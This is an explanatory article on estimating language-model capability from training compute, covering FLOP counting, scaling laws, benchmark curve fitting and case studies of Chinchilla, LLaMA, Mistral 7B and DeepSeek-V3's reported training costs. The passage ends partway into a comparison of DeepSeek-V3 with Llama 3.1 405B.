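# What DeepSeek and other low-compute models show about estimating AI capability from training compute

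## How is a model's capability estimated from its training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Models have tended to improve in a regular way as developers used more compute to train them, so researchers can predict how capable a model is from its training compute alone. This prediction is called a compute-based estimate. Developers make these estimates before committing to an expensive training run, and outside analysts use them to compare companies. Some laws also use training compute to determine which models are subject to extra requirements.

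The Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that challenged the method, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both were near-frontier (close to the best public model at the time) on many published tests, though their reported training compute was far lower than the usual trends would suggest. How much these models count against the method depends on what it predicts and how large its errors usually are.

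The models discussed here are language models, which read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A language model predicts the next token using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The standard formulas cover pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. In this stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which post-training then shapes with examples and rewards.

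### Counting the operations

When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains why this pass costs twice as much: for each layer the computer must find how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the total at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C is therefore

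C = 6 × N × D

If a hypothetical Model A has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule leaves out some computation, chiefly the part of attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) that grows with the length of the passage. The omission rarely matters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate.

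Larger mistakes come from putting the wrong numbers into the rule. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, those used for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens, the same as Model A. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute tenfold. Sources also count operations differently. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, so it gives 2.7 × 10^21 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 130 billion tokens, while the rule above gives 5.2 × 10^21.

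### Checking the count against the hardware

The other route to the same number starts from the machines. Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), and one GPU running for one hour is a GPU-hour. This measures hardware time and says nothing about operations until the analyst knows the chip's speed. Manufacturers publish a peak speed in FLOP/s, operations per second, but no real training run reaches it, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. Hence

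C = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Suppose Model A's developer reports 83,000 GPU-hours on a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the count from parameters and tokens. Developers often don't report their utilisation, but *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. With utilisation in that range, the hardware estimate for Model A is between 0.9 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

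Utilisation can fall below the typical range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% in steady running and 18% once restarts are included, so an analyst who assumed 40% would have overstated that run's compute by a factor of 2.2. The estimate also depends on the number format, because a chip's peak speed differs between formats. Epoch AI cites a small medical model whose compute estimate could change fourfold depending on unreported details of the format and chip features used.

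Agreement between the two routes supports the compute estimate because they use different facts. One uses parameters and tokens, and the other uses chips and hours. If the developer had claimed only 20,000 GPU-hours for Model A, the implied utilisation would be 167%. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so at least one reported figure would have to be false. A claim of 300,000 GPU-hours would imply 11% utilisation, which might mean that the cluster was badly run or that the total includes other experiments. The check is loose because both sets of facts usually come from the same developer, and a developer that left a whole stage of training out of both would still pass.

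Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough detail, and it gives its estimates 90% ranges. These are within a factor of 3 when the developer reports the key facts or little guessing is needed, a factor of 10 when some facts are ambiguous, and a factor of about 31 when the estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### From compute to loss

Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, follows training compute more regularly than other quantities do. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or a test score, to the model's size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a developer divides compute well between size and data, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, so ten times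 the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and separated the effects of size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

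The published Chinchilla constants should be used with caution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and the original fitting program had also stopped too early. Refitting the formula to the recovered points gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

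With these constants, Model A has a size penalty of 0.160 and a data penalty of 0.066, for a loss of 2.04. This corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 13% on the correct next token. A model with 25 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 40% less compute. Model A was trained on 200 tokens per parameter, while the ratio that minimizes training compute under this fit is near 20. A developer may accept the extra training compute because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. An analyst can therefore estimate loss from compute only if the ratio of tokens to parameters is also known, or is similar across the models being compared.

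### From loss to a benchmark score

Few users care about loss, and its values are hard to compare between developers because they depend on the text used and on how the model splits it into tokens. Capability claims are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Small models do no better than chance, larger ones improve quickly over a middle range, and scores level off near 100%.

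The traditional way to fit that curve has two stages. Meta's engineers, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), first related training compute to the probability that a model gives the correct answers on a benchmark, then fitted an S-shaped function from that probability to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, dropped the middle step and modelled accuracy Q directly:

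−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here A and α are new constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks and Q rises from near zero toward 1. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

The evidence comes from 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, scored on twelve benchmarks. For the main test, the team used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a comparison on the same models, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and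 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors compounding from one stage to the next. A version of the direct law with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D) also predicted runs at other token ratios, with an error of 1.8 points.

These results are good, but they cover only a small increase in compute within one family of models. The team did not test mixture-of-experts models or any training after pre-training. When they trained on a plain web dataset instead of their mix of web text, code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance at the same compute. Forecasts over larger increases in compute are less accurate, especially when they are based on models too weak to score at all. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a Stanford team reports that a standard scaling law, fitted on models of at most 10^20 FLOP, gave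 a prediction 13 points too low for a 10^23 FLOP model that scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. When the team gave the small models hints so that they scored above zero, the prediction came within 3 points of the actual score.

For Model A, suppose an analyst fits Apple's form of curve to older models with known compute and scores, and gets this hypothetical trend line.

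| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the trend line |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 6% |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 18% |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 33% |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 50% |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 65% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 76% |

The compute-based estimate for Model A is a score of 50%.

### Measuring a model that beats the line

Now let a Model B, with the same 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, score 60%. One way to state the error is in points: the estimate was 10 too low. The other is to ask how much compute the trend line requires for a score of 60%. On the invented curve the answer is 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by what Model B used gives its compute multiplier:

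5.5 × 10^23 / 1.2 × 10^23 = 4.6

A multiplier of 1 means that the model is on the line. The multiplier is the more useful measure for comparing models on different benchmarks, because a ten-point difference can mean very different things from one benchmark to another.

The numerator is found by reading the curve backwards, from score to compute. Epoch AI does this for models whose developers disclose too little for either direct method. It fits S-shaped curves to scores on many benchmarks, reads off the compute that matches each score, and where possible uses only models of similar efficiency as references. It warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute. If an efficient model's compute is inferred from its scores, the model will always appear to lie on the trend.

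Any doubt about the line also applies to a multiplier calculated from it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the Apple runs and the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and searched for other loss curves that fitted each set at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When extended to 300 times the largest run, these alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. A multiplier of 4.6 would be meaningless against that spread, so it is informative only when the reference models reach, or nearly reach, the score in question.

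### Four ways the estimate can fail

Model B's surplus has several possible explanations, and only one of them is that its developer found a better way to train.

The declared compute may be wrong, and any error changes the multiplier by the same factor. If Model B actually used three times the declared amount, which is the upper end of Epoch AI's narrowest range, its multiplier drops from 4.6 to 1.5.

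Model B may be more efficient than the reference models. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in it, alongside better algorithms. A new model should therefore lie above a trend line fitted to older ones. A multiplier of 4.6 may be quite ordinary if the reference models are several years older, but it would be remarkable if they came out in the same month.

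The developer may have used compute that the count leaves out. The 6ND rule, applied to pre-training tokens, omits reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model produces attempts and an algorithm shifts it towards those that earn a higher reward. If that stage used another 0.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Model B, its multiplier based on total compute is 3.1. The count also omits the compute used for the teacher model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Failed runs and preliminary experiments add to the cost of developing a model, but they distort the capability estimate less, since the figures for the reference models normally leave them out too. Omitting post-training is a bigger problem because its share of compute varies so much between models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than the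 earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

Finally, the benchmark may measure capability inaccurately, for example because test questions leaked into the training text or the developer tuned the model to the style of the test. A small error in the score produces a large error in the multiplier because scores rise slowly with compute. Model B's multiplier would be 2.9 if its true score were 57%, and 7.6 if it were 63%. The effect is larger at high scores. On the invented line, gaining three points takes 1.6 times as much compute for a model at 50%, and 3.1 times as much for a model at 84%.

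## What did Chinchilla, LLaMA and Mistral 7B show before DeepSeek?

DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), Meta's LLaMA (2023) and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B (2023) all outscored much larger models before DeepSeek-V3 did. Their results contradicted predictions based on the number of parameters. They contradicted compute-based predictions less, and to varying degrees, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens.

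### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by training it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." Under their rule, model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of training text D grows as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text.

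Between 2020 and early 2022, developers made language models much larger but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the largest models of the same type had 530 billion by early 2022. When the token count is fixed, compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, so an estimate of capability based on size was about as good as one based on compute.

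Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was a poor way to use compute. In one experiment, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too few parameters, and larger ones ran out of compute before they had been trained on enough text. The best size grew as C^0.49, where C is training compute, and the best number of tokens as C^0.51. Another method gave exponents of 0.50 for both, and a third gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for tokens. Ten times the compute therefore calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the text.

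The loss formula explains why the two should grow together. At the best split, moving a little compute from size to data leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The fitted α and β are almost equal, so the size penalty and the data penalty must also stay almost equal as the budget grows. This requires N and D to increase at nearly the same rate. The constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give exponents of 0.51 for size and 0.49 for data.

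Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured early in a run were higher than a complete short run would have given. Models trained with little compute therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly as compute increased. Most of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best size follows a slightly different trend in larger models.

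How researchers count parameters also matters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pearce and Song in which including the embedding parameters raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. With a higher α, the size penalty shrinks faster as the model grows, which leaves more of the compute for data. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter under every interpretation.

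Chinchilla directly tested the new rule. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND estimate is 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion tokens and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher, so the difference between the two budgets is within the uncertainty of the count.

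Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, while the larger Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four.

An analyst using compute alone would have predicted the same score for both models, and so would have missed at least one of them by 3.8 points or more. The full loss formula ranks them correctly. With the refitted constants, it predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Gopher has a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, while Chinchilla's penalties are 0.082 and 0.075. A balanced model, one that splits its compute optimally between size and data, would reach Gopher's loss with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what Gopher used. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data used to fit the formula, which stopped at 16 billion parameters.

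Chinchilla therefore refuted both Kaplan's allocation rule and estimates based on parameter count. It did not refute estimates based on training compute, provided that the analyst checks how the developer divided that compute between parameters and data. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text.

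### LLaMA against GPT-3 and PaLM

LLaMA is a family of four models that Meta released in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks and that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with Google's PaLM-540B. Unlike Chinchilla, these models also used much less compute than their rivals.

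Training LLaMA-13B on 1.0 trillion tokens took 6 × (13.0 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, 4.0 times as much. Training LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. PaLM-540B used 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, 4.6 times as much as LLaMA-65B.

The hardware figures support Meta's side of the comparison. Meta reports using 135,168 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours to train LLaMA-13B and 1,022,362 to train LLaMA-65B. At the A100's peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, these figures imply utilisation of 51% and 48%, respectively, near the top of the usual range.

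| | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 | LLaMA-65B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.8 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| MMLU | 46.9 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday scenes) | 79.2 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.0 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
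| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.7 | 51.4 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17.8 | not given | 50.9 | 56.5 |

LLaMA-13B roughly matched GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. Some of that advantage comes from GPT-3's poor balance between parameters and training data, at only 1.7 tokens per parameter. On the refitted formula, a balanced model would need 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to reach GPT-3's loss. LLaMA-13B had the opposite imbalance, at 77 tokens per parameter, and a balanced model would match its loss with 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The first figure is still 2.9 times the second, so most of the fourfold difference needs another explanation.

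Algorithmic progress is the obvious explanation, since LLaMA-13B came out almost three years after GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues used several architectural improvements that others had developed in the meantime, and filtered their web text for quality. An analyst in 2023 who used GPT-3 as the reference would have underestimated LLaMA-13B even after correcting for balance. This is the first of the three cases in which a compute-based estimate really failed, and it failed because the reference was old.

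The PaLM result is weaker evidence because LLaMA-65B beat PaLM on some tests but scored 5.9 points lower on MMLU. PaLM was also poorly balanced, at 1.4 tokens per parameter. By the same calculation, it used 1.7 times as much compute as a balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. Chinchilla is a better comparison because its compute was within 10% of LLaMA-65B's and its balance was similar. LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on most common-sense tests but scored 4 points lower on MMLU. Overall, the two models' performance was about as close as their compute would suggest.

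Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA did worse on MMLU because its training text included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rivals had up to 2 terabytes of books. They offer the same explanation for why Gopher beat GPT-3 on MMLU when the two were comparable on other tests. Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%, according to DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021), although Gopher had less than twice GPT-3's compute. If the explanation is right, the choice of training text can change an MMLU score by many points at similar compute.

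### Why developers train small models for longer

The Chinchilla rule would give a 13-billion-parameter model about 260 billion tokens. Meta used almost four times as many. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that the rule is optimal only for a fixed amount of training compute. The rule leaves out the compute used for inference (running the finished model), which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Including inference favours smaller models.

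Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the scaling law. For a required loss, they looked for the size and token count that minimize

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its working life. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer can reach the same loss. Having 6 billion fewer parameters saves 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP on inference, while the longer training costs about 0.7 × 10^22 more. The net saving is 1.7 × 10^22, or 17% of the total.

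Small models keep improving as they are trained on more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, using from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found no point at which the loss stopped falling, though only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. However, a formula fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, as most of the Chinchilla runs were, overestimated the benefit of additional text.

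As a result, size became a very poor guide to capability. LLaMA-7B, trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% on MMLU. Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens from an improved mix of text, scored 45.3%. Developers have since trained small models on far more tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B as trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. That amounts to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3 used, for a model with 1% of GPT-3's parameters.

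Long training also makes compute-based estimates too high if they assume a balanced model. On the refitted formula, a balanced model would reach the loss of Qwen3-1.7B with about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, 3% of the compute that Alibaba used. The true share may be lower, given what Sardana and colleagues found about additional text. A heavily trained small model can therefore seem to use compute inefficiently even when its developer's methods are excellent.

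### Mistral 7B and the missing token count

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 2 13B on every benchmark they tried and scored 60.1% on MMLU. They published the model's dimensions but neither the number of training tokens nor the GPU-hours, so readers can't calculate its training compute from either figure.

An analyst can still work out what different token counts would imply. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides a reference line because Meta trained all four sizes on 2.0 trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model used 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP and scored 54.8% on MMLU, while the 34-billion-parameter model used 4.1 × 10^23 and scored 62.6%. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale of compute gives 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP for a score of 60.1%. The multipliers in the table use that figure.

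| Assumed tokens | Mistral 7B's compute (FLOP) | Llama 2 13B's compute ÷ Mistral 7B's | Compute multiplier on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 8 trillion | 3.4 × 10^23 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

All four counts are plausible. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on 1 trillion tokens before Mistral 7B came out, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion the year after. If Mistral 7B was trained on more than 3.7 trillion tokens, it used more compute than the model it beat. At about 7 trillion, it would lie exactly on the Llama 2 line, and longer training alone would explain its high score. The multipliers are also approximate because each company ran its own tests.

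Jiang and colleagues measured efficiency in parameters rather than training compute. They calculated that a Llama 2 model would need to be more than three times as large to match Mistral 7B on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU, and 1.9 times as large on tests of knowledge. These ratios carry over to training compute only if Mistral 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama 2 was. They matter to a user who pays to run the model, whatever the token count was. Jiang and colleagues likewise argued that scaling research should consider inference cost alongside capability and training cost.

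### Fewer parameters and less compute

A smaller model does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train. The LLaMA paper describes LLaMA-13B as "more than 10× smaller" than GPT-3, but training it took a quarter as much compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took no less compute to train. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the rival was larger or used more compute.

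| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Rival | Size ratio | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | Gopher | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | GPT-3 | 13 | 4.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | PaLM-540B | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | unpublished (1–8 trillion assumed) | 0.4–3.4 × 10^23 | Llama 2 13B | 1.9 | 0.5–3.7 |

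## How accurate were DeepSeek-V3's reported compute and cost?

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $5.576 million. Both figures are plausible for training the finished model, and they imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. They exclude earlier research, staff and most of the company's hardware, so they are a poor measure of V3's total development cost. In January 2025, much of the press and many investors mistook them for that total.

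### The reported figures

DeepSeek reported V3's compute and cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published with the model. It trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 in the number formats used for AI, but it exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly.

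| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is extra training on long passages, which raised the length of text V3 can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. The $2 rental price is an assumption, not a record of what DeepSeek paid.

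### Checking the compute

The report gives no total in FLOP, but the 6ND rule supplies one. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The pre-training hours come to 9.6 × 10^9 GPU-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The H800's peak is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. The implied utilisation is 35%, within the usual range of 30–50%.

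*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts V3's training at about 250 billion FLOP per token. The 6ND rule gives a lower figure, 222 billion, because it leaves out part of the attention computation.

An outsider can calculate the missing part from V3's published dimensions. The model has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads (units that relate tokens to one another in parallel). Comparing a token with one earlier token takes 320 multiplications and 320 additions per head, or about 5 million FLOP across the model. During pre-training, a token had on average 2,048 others before it, so these comparisons took about 10.2 billion FLOP per token. Including the backward pass triples this to 31 billion, which brings the total to 253 billion FLOP per token.

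Some engineers also count comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use. The choice of method changes V3's total by about a quarter.

| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Total for pre-training (FLOP) | Implied speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only (6ND) | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 35% |
| Parameters and attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^14 | 39% |
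| Parameters and all attention comparisons | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 44% |

The speeds in the last two rows match the measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, which lists 3.85 × 10^14 and 4.32 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The time per training step fits too. Each step processed 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens in 19.9 seconds, or 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. The 6ND figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is best for comparing V3 with other models, since analysts usually calculate those models' compute the same way.

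Utilisation looks lower when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, which an H800 can process about twice as fast as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an independent reconstruction, gives an implied utilisation of 23% of the 8-bit peak. That figure assumes a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek describes. For the faster version, utilisation is about 18%.

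Understating its hours would have made DeepSeek's utilisation look high, so the low figure doesn't suggest that it did so. Epoch AI attributes the low speed to the traffic that a mixture-of-experts model creates. V3's experts are on different chips, so in each of 58 layers the cluster must send a list of 7,168 numbers to eight experts for every token. Over the whole run this comes to about 10^20 bytes, enough to keep the links between machines busy for 11 days. That counts only the data sent to the experts in the forward pass. Returning the results and running the backward pass multiply the traffic several times. DeepSeek overlapped much of this communication with calculation, but some loss of speed was likely.

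Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, also found the reported hours sufficient to train the model. It put the cluster's combined 8-bit peak at 3.97 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a training run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take less than ten days, compared with the 54 days DeepSeek reported.

Press's reconstruction is weaker evidence, although it seems to agree even better with DeepSeek's figures. He applied general formulas to V3's dimensions and got 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. His way of counting operations halved the total. He also assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, when DeepSeek used about 4,000, which raised the total by about 60% and partly cancelled the halving. With the usual way of counting and the correct passage length, his formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens. That fits DeepSeek's own count,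 but at the chip speed he assumed, that much computation would take 3.4 million GPU-hours.

### What rests on DeepSeek's word

All these reconstructions take some of their inputs from DeepSeek. The model's size is the easiest input to verify because anyone can download V3. Epoch AI calculated from the dimensions in the public configuration file that V3's routed experts, 256 per layer, have 653 billion parameters in total. In each of these layers, V3 sends each token to eight routed experts and to one more expert that handles every token. These nine experts per layer account for about 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. Most of the rest are in attention and in the layers that convert between tokens and numbers.

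The downloaded files don't show how many tokens DeepSeek used. If it trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens instead of the reported 14.8 trillion, the training compute would be 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported hours would then imply about 35% of the 8-bit peak, which would be remarkable but possible for a model of this design. There is no particular reason to suspect such an error, since Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size, and DeepSeek reports that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. V3's high scores aren't evidence of hidden training either, because the dispute is over whether a model can score that well with so little compute.

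DeepSeek is also the only source for the number of training attempts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training was stable, and the team never had to return to an earlier saved version. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes a sequence of tests on small models, a little tuning at large scale and then one full training run. An undisclosed failed run could have doubled the cost without changing the compute used to train the released model.

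There is little evidence about the hardware. In January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about documents it had obtained from Nvidia, which included the figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* reports the committee chairman's claim that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical help, so Nvidia's staff may have known how the training went. But the sentence quoted from Nvidia's records matches one in DeepSeek's report word for word, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it.

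DeepSeek has also published its software for 8-bit matrix multiplication and for communication between chips, so outside engineers can test whether those parts are as fast as the company claims. They can't repeat the full training run because DeepSeek has not released the training data.

DeepSeek had a motive to report low numbers. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, points out that a Chinese company facing chip restrictions gains from showing that it can do more with fewer resources. The article still treats the figure for the final training run as a useful measure of efficiency, and Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting.

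### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the natural model to compare with V3. It was the largest open model when V3 came out, and Meta trained it on H100s, so the GPU-hours are comparable. Interconnects reports that training took 30.8 million GPU-hours on a cluster of more than 16,000 chips.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 11 |
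| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion | 1.0 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million | 11 |
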